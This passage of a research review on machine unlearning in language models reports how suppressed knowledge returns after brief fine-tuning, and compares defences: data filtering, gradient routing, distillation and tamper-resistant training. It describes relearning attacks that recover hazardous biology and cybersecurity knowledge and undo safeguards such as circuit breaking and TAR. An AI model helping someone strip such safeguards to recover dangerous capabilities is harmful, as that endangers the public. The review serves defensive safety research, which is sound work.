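The results were quite different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning just before removing them. RMU again left most of the birthdays recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so if the original model scored close to 100%, these two methods left almost nothing to recover.

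Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning had stored the birthdays superficially, like the thin wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. The weights of such a model are w₀ + Δ, where w₀ comes from pretraining and Δ is the small change made by fine-tuning. If the birthdays exist only in Δ, an unlearning method can remove them by cancelling Δ, and gradient ascent on similar sentences pushes the weights in roughly the opposite direction to Δ. Facts from pretraining have no separate Δ to cancel. They may have appeared in the training data in many wordings, during the same long run that taught the model everything else.

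Deeb and Roger tested only one set of newly taught facts, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the difference matters for unlearning evaluations, which commonly use invented facts because nobody can guess them. In the TOFU benchmark, for example, researchers teach a model about 200 fictitious authors and then try to remove what it learned about some of them. A method that does well on TOFU may do much worse on dangerous knowledge from pretraining. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found that most unlearning runs on TOFU barely changed how sensitive the model was to its weights. They point out that removing the traces of a little fine-tuning may not require a larger change.

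### A comparison with networks that never saw the data

Image classifiers can be small enough to retrain from scratch without the data to be forgotten, which shows researchers exactly what successful unlearning should produce. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, trained networks on 50,000 small pictures in ten categories, then used various methods to make them unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. For comparison, they trained other networks without those 500 pictures.

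The comparison networks, which were trained without the 500 aeroplane pictures, still recognised about 50% of them because they had trained on other aeroplane pictures. Many unlearning methods also reduced accuracy on the 500 pictures to about 50%, so they seemed to have worked by this measure. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of network on the retain set, which contained none of the 500 pictures. Accuracy on those pictures rose to nearly 100% in the unlearned networks but stayed at 50% in the comparison networks.

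This control is as strict as Hess and colleagues' twin networks. The unlearned and comparison networks saw the same pictures during fine-tuning, so the extra 50 points must come from what the unlearned networks had retained about the removed pictures. The difference appeared only with unusual pictures, because a network that has seen thousands of aeroplanes recognises a typical one whether or not it was in the training data.

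Siddiqui and colleagues found that two measurements predicted how well an unlearning method resisted recovery. The first is the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights, which was largest for the most resistant methods. The second is linear mode connectivity, which depends on the loss at points along that line. If the loss stays low all the way, a little fine-tuning may bring the unlearned network back to the original, but a region of high loss between them makes recovery harder.

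They then designed methods that add a term to the training loss to push the weights away from their original values while the network trains to stay accurate on retained pictures. These methods resisted recovery much better than those that act only on outputs or representations. By contrast, Siddiqui and colleagues found that TAR, an earlier method designed to resist tampering, added no protection to networks that had already undergone unlearning.

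These networks were small, and the aim was to remove individual pictures, which is a much better-defined task than removing knowledge of a subject.

### When relearning fails

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish reversible from irreversible forgetting by comparing performance at three points. If E₀, Eᵤ and Eᵣ are a model's scores before unlearning, after unlearning and after a brief period of relearning, then

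reversible: Eᵤ ≪ Eᵣ ≈ E₀

irreversible: Eᵤ ≈ Eᵣ ≪ E₀

Successful erasure requires both the second pattern and a loss of knowledge confined to the forget set. If the loss extends beyond that set, the method has also damaged the model's other abilities.

Xu and colleagues tested six methods on Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, using scientific abstracts and computer code. In the hardest test, the model processed 100 removal requests in a row. The table gives results for three of the methods at two learning rates, one six times the other.

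| Accuracy after unlearning → after relearning | Forget set (originally 78.9%) | Retain set (originally 65.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, lower rate | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, higher rate | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| NPO, lower rate | 51.0% → 82.7% | 52.3% → 65.5% |
| NPO, higher rate | 37.8% → 57.0% | 37.9% → 45.6% |
| Random labels, lower rate | 0.1% → 80.8% | 0.4% → 65.3% |
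| Random labels, higher rate | 0.0% → 4.3% | 0.0% → 2.8% |

At the lower rate, gradient ascent seemed to have destroyed the model, but brief relearning restored almost everything. At the higher rate, the damage was permanent but also affected the retain set. None of the 24 combinations of method and setting that Xu and colleagues report for this model ended with both low accuracy on the forget set and near-original accuracy on the retain set.

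These results are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than Deeb and Roger's. Relearning often used the forget set itself, so the model could have learned some of that text from scratch, and in several runs its accuracy ended above the original level. The internal measurements are more informative. When forgetting was reversible, the main directions of the model's activity had changed little, while irreversible forgetting came with large changes across many layers. Xu and colleagues argue that small weight changes near the output can disrupt the model's answers while leaving its underlying representations largely intact.

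### Why unlearning comes undone

In 2026, three research groups proposed explanations for why so little training is needed to reverse unlearning. All three attribute this to something the forget set shares with other data, but they disagree about what it is.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the dominant directions of a model's representations, the few directions along which activity varies most from one token to another. They found that unlearning mostly moves representations along these directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of that movement. Changes along the minor directions are smaller but last better. In a simplified linear model, they derive the share of the change along direction k that relearning reverses:

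recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of activity along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, relearning that reverses 99% of the change along the first reverses only about 4.5% of the change along the second. This holds only if the relearning data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set. Palit and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary forgetting, where a shift common to all the old facts was easy to reverse but the changes to individual facts were not.

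Xiao and colleagues tested the idea by removing the dominant directions from the calculation of the unlearning loss. They also combined this with an existing technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, after a test like Deeb and Roger's. MLP Breaking, the last method in the table, is designed to make the output of certain layers perpendicular to their original output.

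| Unlearning method | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after relearning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with edited loss | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU with edited gradients | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU with both | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

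The last result is impressive, since guessing would score 25% and the model kept nearly all its general knowledge. But editing the loss alone barely reduced RMU's recovery, which fits the theory poorly. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the weight updates can still move the dominant directions even when the loss excludes them, which may explain this.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) attribute relearning to the form of the sentences. They made a model forget ten of TOFU's fictitious authors, then tested whether it could again give their full names. One relearning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another kept the sentence structure but asked for the full names of different authors. This second set was about twice as similar to the forgotten questions (0.45 compared with 0.23, where 1 means identical), measured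 by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another.

Training on questions with the same structure consistently restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the forgotten authors. In one comparison after gradient ascent, the questions about the authors restored none of the names, even though those questions contained the names, while the similarly worded ones restored them after a few steps. Unlearning had apparently taught the model to avoid answering a certain kind of question, and training on that kind of question reversed this.

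An earlier benchmark, BLUR, found that relearning worked best with data on the forgotten topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that its datasets differed in size, so the model trained for more steps on some than on others. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best score along the way, most of the advantage of on-topic data disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about the books. Rewriting the forget set in varied sentence structures before unlearning made the removal more durable. But their main evidence comes from TOFU, whose questions are unusually uniform and whose facts the model learned in fine-tuning, so sentence form may matter less for knowledge from pretraining.

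*Distance Is Not Enough*, by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), is a direct reply to Siddiqui and colleagues that focuses on which weights change. In the two-weight network, training left a weight unchanged if its input was zero. Likewise, if a unit is active on forgotten material but inactive on harmless text, fine-tuning on harmless text can't change its outgoing weights. Unlearning that alters those weights should therefore last, while changes to weights that both kinds of text use are easy to reverse.

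Their score for an unlearned model, the forget–retain alignment gap, is

gap = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

D lists the squared change in each weight, F lists how much more each weight matters for the forget set than for the retain set, R lists how much more each weight matters for the retain set than for the forget set, and cos is cosine similarity. A high score means that unlearning concentrated on weights that matter mainly for the forget set.

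In 30 working models unlearned on TOFU, the score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with how much forgotten text came back, compared with −0.36 for the plain distance the weights had moved (−1 would be a perfect prediction). When Chen and colleagues left out models made with their own method, the correlations were −0.74 for the score and −0.10 for distance. Distance is a poor predictor because random damage can also move the weights a long way. The score separates selective methods from the rest more reliably than it ranks methods such as gradient ascent and NPO against each other, and the reasoning behind it is weaker when the relearning data include forgotten material.

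Their own method sets the selected weights to zero, which can remove knowledge durably but also damage other abilities. In a 14-billion-weight model, it reduced accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and accuracy was 41.7% after fine-tuning on retained data. MMLU accuracy also fell, from 78.8% to 66.8%. RMU lowered MMLU accuracy by less than a point, but the model's WMDP accuracy rose from 47.9% to 55.2% after fine-tuning.

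The three explanations may describe the same weakness. In Hinton and Plaut's linear networks, retraining on some items helped others to the extent that their gradients overlapped. Such overlap could come from dominant directions, sentence structure or shared weights, and sentence structure might be one source of the dominant directions. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If structure is the main cause, varied wording should protect a model even when unlearning still acts on dominant directions. No experiment has compared the three remedies in the same model.

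### Low recovery in damaged models

TRIAGE, the evaluation that Ataee and Triantafillou propose, checks whether an unlearned model resists relearning because the method worked or because the model no longer functions. It uses the Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation uses to measure how much a task depends on each weight. For a collection of text, it computes

change = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖

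where F lists the Fisher information for every weight examined. It does so for the forget set, for related material that the model should keep, such as ordinary biology, and for general text.

Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B to remove the dangerous knowledge in WMDP, then put 11 of the resulting models through the same short relearning procedure.

| Effect of unlearning on the weights' sensitivity | Methods | WMDP accuracy regained |
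|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | Three methods | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Large change for the forget set, small for general text | RMU, NPO and three others | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Large change for general text | Gradient ascent, gradient difference and one other | 0 to 1.2 points |

Models in the first and last rows regained almost nothing. The methods in the first row had barely altered the model, so it had lost no knowledge that relearning could restore. The methods in the last row had ruined the model. Gradient ascent raised its perplexity on general text about a thousandfold and sharply reduced its accuracy on general questions. Only the models in the middle row had forgotten something and still worked. All of them recovered some of what they had forgotten, and the RMU model regained 27 points.

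The more a method changed the model's sensitivity on the forget set, the more accuracy tended to return, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Part of this correlation may arise because a model can regain only the accuracy it lost. The method in the middle row that forgot least had lost 9% of its original accuracy on the forget set, while RMU had lost 48%. RMU had also lost 28% of its accuracy on related material it was supposed to keep, and it was the only method whose changes were larger for the forget set than for that related material.

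Collapse doesn't prove that the knowledge has gone, either, since relearning rescued some of Xu and colleagues' collapsed models.

### What recovered answers show

A model's multiple-choice score can rise after fine-tuning without the forgotten knowledge returning. In a small 2026 analysis, researchers fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, which contain no biology. In a version made with gradient difference, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 26% to 54%, but MMLU accuracy also rose from 25% to 55%. Unlearning had broken the model as a whole, and fine-tuning had repaired it. A version made with NPO gained 22 points on the biology questions, but its written answers remained incoherent.

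In the same analysis, removing a direction that unlearning had introduced into the model's activity also raised scores without retraining. Written reasoning supported only 40% of the recovered answers in an RMU model and 47% in a model trained with a variant of RMU. The rest either had no supporting reasoning or contradicted themselves.

Those percentages should be compared with a baseline, because unlearning had damaged the models' reasoning in general. On questions that the two models had answered correctly all along, the reasoning supported the answer only 63% and 60% of the time. In the original model, about 7% of answers were contradictory. The samples were small, so the percentages are rough.

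Poor reasoning makes a recovered score less useful for judging danger, since someone seeking harmful help needs a correct explanation more than the right multiple-choice letter. The score is still useful for testing whether the knowledge was removed. After the mathematics training, the RMU model's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 28% to 70%, close to the original 73%, while its MMLU accuracy fell by three points. Neither guessing nor a general improvement in the model can explain that rise, and school mathematics could not have taught the model the answers.

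## Whether a capability can be removed for good

Anyone with a model's weights and enough text about dangerous viruses can teach the model about them, even if it never knew the subject. At best, removal makes relearning as slow as first-time learning, a saving of zero in Ebbinghaus's terms. Most unlearning methods fall far short of this. Developers can instead keep the dangerous material out of the training data, confine what the model learns from it to weights they later delete, copy an unlearned model's behaviour into a fresh network, or harden the finished model against relearning.

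### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data that included text on biology that could help someone make a weapon and others on data with that text filtered out. To build the filter, they used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. They kept every pretraining document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. A small classifier could then sort the remaining 8% or so, using less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded all the remaining documents.

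A model can score 46% on the biology part of WMDP, the benchmark of dangerous knowledge, by always choosing the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and their general abilities showed no decline.

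The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, which took about 10,000 steps, or 17 hours on two high-end processors. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of this training. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of it as models with those safeguards. One of the safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous text produces internal activity at right angles to the activity it produced before.

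Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, a milder attack, gives clearer evidence that the knowledge was absent. It quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Such text can bring hidden knowledge back into use, but it can hardly teach a model the answers to specialised questions about viruses.

The best objection to filtering is that a model can still use information it didn't learn in training if that information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A model with a search tool could find this information itself. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer. O'Brien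 and colleagues reply that someone who can search for the information gains little from the model, though a capable model might still help that person understand it.

They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost, so good training data may be the greater obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests, which contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, cost more than $200,000.

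Filtering training data seems to work better for knowledge than for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and harmful content filtered out, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. Adding documents with deliberately wrong biology to the training data did not help either, and often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology.

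### Confining the knowledge to weights that can be deleted

How well a filter works depends on how accurately documents are labelled. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A stricter filter lets less dangerous text through but discards more useful text.

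Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced gradient routing, which reserves part of the network for unwanted material. During backpropagation, the method blocks some of the gradients from text labelled as unwanted, so that this text mainly changes the reserved part. The developer deletes that part after training.

The method can also capture related unlabelled text, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labelled examples create useful features in the reserved part. Those features also respond to similar unlabelled text and reduce the model's errors on it, so the other weights have less to learn. In one demonstration, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal activity. After training, the readout weights for "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Texas" were also among those most closely aligned with that number.

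In the main test, the researchers used a model with 28 million weights and a set of children's stories, from which they tried to remove those that mentioned forests or trees. They then retrained the model on 64 of the unwanted stories. Routing removed more than filtering when only some of the unwanted stories were labeled, and the difference survived retraining, but filtering was more durable when all of them were labeled. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed.

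A test on a larger model, with 700 million weights, is less convincing. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words to reserved units and then deleted those units. This raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text, but by 1.94 on ordinary text. After a short repair on ordinary text and retraining on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level for virology and only 0.03 above it for ordinary text. So some of the removal lasted, but retraining on two documents is a very mild attack compared with one that uses 305 million tokens.

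Shilov and colleagues refined the method by applying the mask to the weight updates themselves:

w → w − η m g

Here g is the slope for a weight, η is the learning rate and m is the mask. When the text has the unwanted label, m is 0 for ordinary weights and 1 for the reserved ones. When the text has a safe label, the reserved weights are set to zero while the model makes its predictions, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains both sets of weights.

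To measure how much still leaked into the ordinary weights, they trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, leaving 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. They then tried to remove the Spanish. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but commercial models are far larger.

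They then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Afterwards, they fine-tuned each model on a mixture of half biology and half other text. The table shows how much of this fine-tuning each model needed to predict biology as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method of removal | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
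| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Routing and deletion | 350 | 92 million |

Relearning took 86% less training for the RMU model than for the strictly filtered model, but no less for the routed model. The routed model's resistance may partly reflect general damage, because it was also slightly worse on other subjects. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at an equal level of general ability. In that comparison, the later part of its relearning matched that of a model filtered for biology alone, which was still far slower than the RMU model's.

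Routing slowed training on general knowledge by 5% to 6%. A larger drawback is that the developer must choose the subject and train the model from scratch. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, because models this small cannot answer enough questions about weapons for a direct test. Shilov and colleagues expect a routed model to be as vulnerable as a filtered one to information in the prompt.

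### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

A developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model is too late to use filtering or routing. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) start from such a model in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They apply an ordinary unlearning method and then use distillation, which trains a second network (the student) to reproduce the probabilities that the first (the teacher) gives to each possible next token.

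Training a network to behave as if it lacks a capability does not necessarily remove that capability, because networks can give nearly identical answers and still hold very different amounts of hidden knowledge. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only model in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one relearned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

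A network with two weights in a row shows why distilling an unlearned network into a fresh student doesn't pass on the knowledge left in it. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and has learned to output 1 for an input of 1 by setting both weights to 1. Unlearning changes b to 0, so the output is 0, but a is still 1. A student that starts with both weights at 0.01 already outputs almost 0, so training it to copy the unlearned network barely changes its weights. If someone then retrains both networks on the original answer, the slope for b is the error multiplied by a, which is at first about 100 times larger in the unlearned network, so that network recovers far sooner. Distillation could not pass on the teacher's first weight because the student learned only from the teacher's outputs, which were 0 regardless of that weight.

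Knowledge that still affects the teacher's outputs can pass to the student. Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. A teacher made with RMU still had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, and only 62% on addition and subtraction. A teacher trained instead to spread its probability evenly over all tokens scored 1.3% and 80% on the same pairs. Distillation made both removals more durable, but it worked less well with the RMU teacher.

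Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model partly and repairing it by distillation. They set the student's starting weights to

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

where θ_unlearned is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give a new weight of 0.212. An α of 0 leaves the model as it was, while setting both α and β to 1 produces an entirely random start.

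More damage made relearning slower but took more computation to repair. In the Korean test, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the computation spent, and discarding 20% of the old weights was enough to help. In the arithmetic test, at least 55% had to be discarded. At the strongest settings, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60% to 80% as much computation as that retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

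The evidence is weaker for real dangerous knowledge. For the WMDP test, Lee and colleagues shrank every weight in Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, by a quarter without adding noise. Distillation again slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. The researchers attribute this to limited distillation, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. The type of damage may also matter, because shrinking all the weights by the same proportion keeps their relative sizes the same, so any deeper removal has to come from the training that follows.

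For a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one, unlearning first adds little to the bill.

### Hardening the finished model

Tamper-resistant training tries to protect the original network without rebuilding it. The method, called TAR, repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on dangerous data, then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the safeguard would survive it. It also trains on harmless data to keep the model useful. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that TAR was the first method to withstand the attacks they considered.

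TAR's claimed resistance to fine-tuning depends on the attacks considered. O'Brien and colleagues cite two later evaluations, including one by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues in 2024, which found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. It also failed to protect Siddiqui and colleagues' image networks. A defender can test only a limited number of datasets, learning rates and training lengths, while an attacker can keep trying others, so a successful defence shows only that the tested attacks failed. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that the problem persists.

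Among the newer methods, Xiao and colleagues' method has the strongest result on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, but progress in biology looks slower. On the biology questions, an RMU model recovered to 49.8%, and removing the dominant directions from its gradients lowered this only to 47.6%. The original model had scored 64.0%.

The theory from Xiao and colleagues also doesn't rule out a patient attacker restoring the capability. By their formula, changes along the minor directions only take longer to reverse. They add that updates along these directions tend to cancel out across a batch of examples, so even unlimited relearning would not reliably rebuild the old representations. But an attacker doesn't need to rebuild them if the model can learn the facts again, perhaps in another form.

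### How the way of teaching affects removal

All these methods leave the original training unchanged, apart from the choice of data. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) varied the wording of the training data but kept the facts the same. They fine-tuned several language models on invented biographies that gave each fact in either one wording or three, then tried to remove some of the facts.

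They used gradient ascent and a second method that works by subtraction. It trains a copy of the model intensively on the unwanted facts, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction:

θ_unlearned = θ − α (θ_copy − θ)

For each method, they varied the strength of removal and measured how much other knowledge the model lost as it forgot the unwanted facts. They tested both kinds of knowledge with wordings the model had not seen.

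Facts taught in three wordings were harder to remove than facts taught in one. But removal did less damage when the facts to be kept had been taught in three wordings, and the overall balance between removing some facts and keeping others was better when all the facts had been taught that way. This is possibly because varied wording helps a model store facts in a more orderly way, which makes it easier to change one without disturbing another.

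Removing a fact from a model was also much harder when the paragraph that taught it contained other facts to be kept. It was easier when each fact had its own sentence, or when everything in the paragraph was to be removed. A developer who trains a model on customers' records could therefore put each person's details in a separate passage, in case a customer later asks to have theirs removed.

These results concern facts learned in fine-tuning, and the main scores measure what the models produce rather than how quickly they relearn. The results may still help explain why Deeb and Roger found pretrained facts so persistent, since pretraining text often mixes many facts in one passage. Wu and colleagues suggest varying the wording and putting facts in separate passages to make later removal easier, but this requires planning for removal before training.

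### Who controls the weights

The methods that leave the least behind intervene earliest or rebuild most of the network.

| Approach | Stage | Main cost | Evidence of durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Before pretraining | Up to about 8% of documents, and under 1% extra computation for the classifier | Resisted up to 10,000 steps of relearning at 6.9 billion weights |
| Routing and deletion | During pretraining | 5% to 6% more computation and a slight loss of general ability | As slow to relearn as a filtered model, at 254 million weights |
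| Unlearning, then distillation | After pretraining | Up to 60% to 80% of the computation for retraining | As slow to relearn as a filtered model, at 100 million weights; partial at 2 billion |
| Hardening | After pretraining | Further training, with simulated attacks in TAR | Mixed; the best 2026 result still allowed some recovery |

Filtering has the strongest evidence because O'Brien and colleagues tested it on the largest models trained from scratch and with the longest attack. Routing may become the better choice where labels are poor, if its advantage holds in much larger models. Distillation is the most promising repair for a model that already exists, but it has only partly worked on dangerous knowledge.

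Whether a developer needs to remove a capability permanently depends largely on who controls the weights. People use a closed model through the developer's servers, so the developer can screen prompts and answers, suspend accounts and correct the model when a safeguard fails. If outsiders cannot change the weights, they cannot retrain the model to recover suppressed knowledge, and suppression may be enough as long as the other controls work.

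Suppressing a capability instead of deleting it has advantages. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) put the whole effect of unlearning into small add-on matrices, about 0.2% the size of a model with 7 billion weights. The original weights don't change, so a developer can switch the add-on off to reverse a mistake or handle a new request. A developer could also give trusted medical researchers a fuller version of a model than other people get. With routing, a single training run provides both versions, the model before the deletion and the model after it. A model trained on filtered data could instead consult a restricted database, in which case its ability to use supplied information becomes an advantage.

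Still, screening is unlikely to stop every harmful prompt, and someone could steal the weights, so O'Brien and colleagues see filtering as useful for closed models too. By the end of 2025, Shilov and colleagues listed OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that filter their pretraining data. In the statements that O'Brien and colleagues had reviewed a few months earlier, developers did not explain exactly what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result, so outsiders cannot tell how close these models come to the ones in *Deep Ignorance*.

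None of the controls around a closed model carry over to an open-weight one. As *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes, a developer cannot restrict access to weights that anyone can download, or screen prompts on someone else's computer. Users can leave out a safeguard that is separate from the weights, and if it is built into the weights, they can fine-tune the model until the suppressed knowledge returns. The same paper found no evidence in public documents that leading open-weight developers had thoroughly tested what their models could do without safeguards, although OpenAI published such tests for gpt-oss soon afterwards.

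A developer also cannot recall downloaded copies, so if someone finds a better attack a year after release, it will work on all of them.
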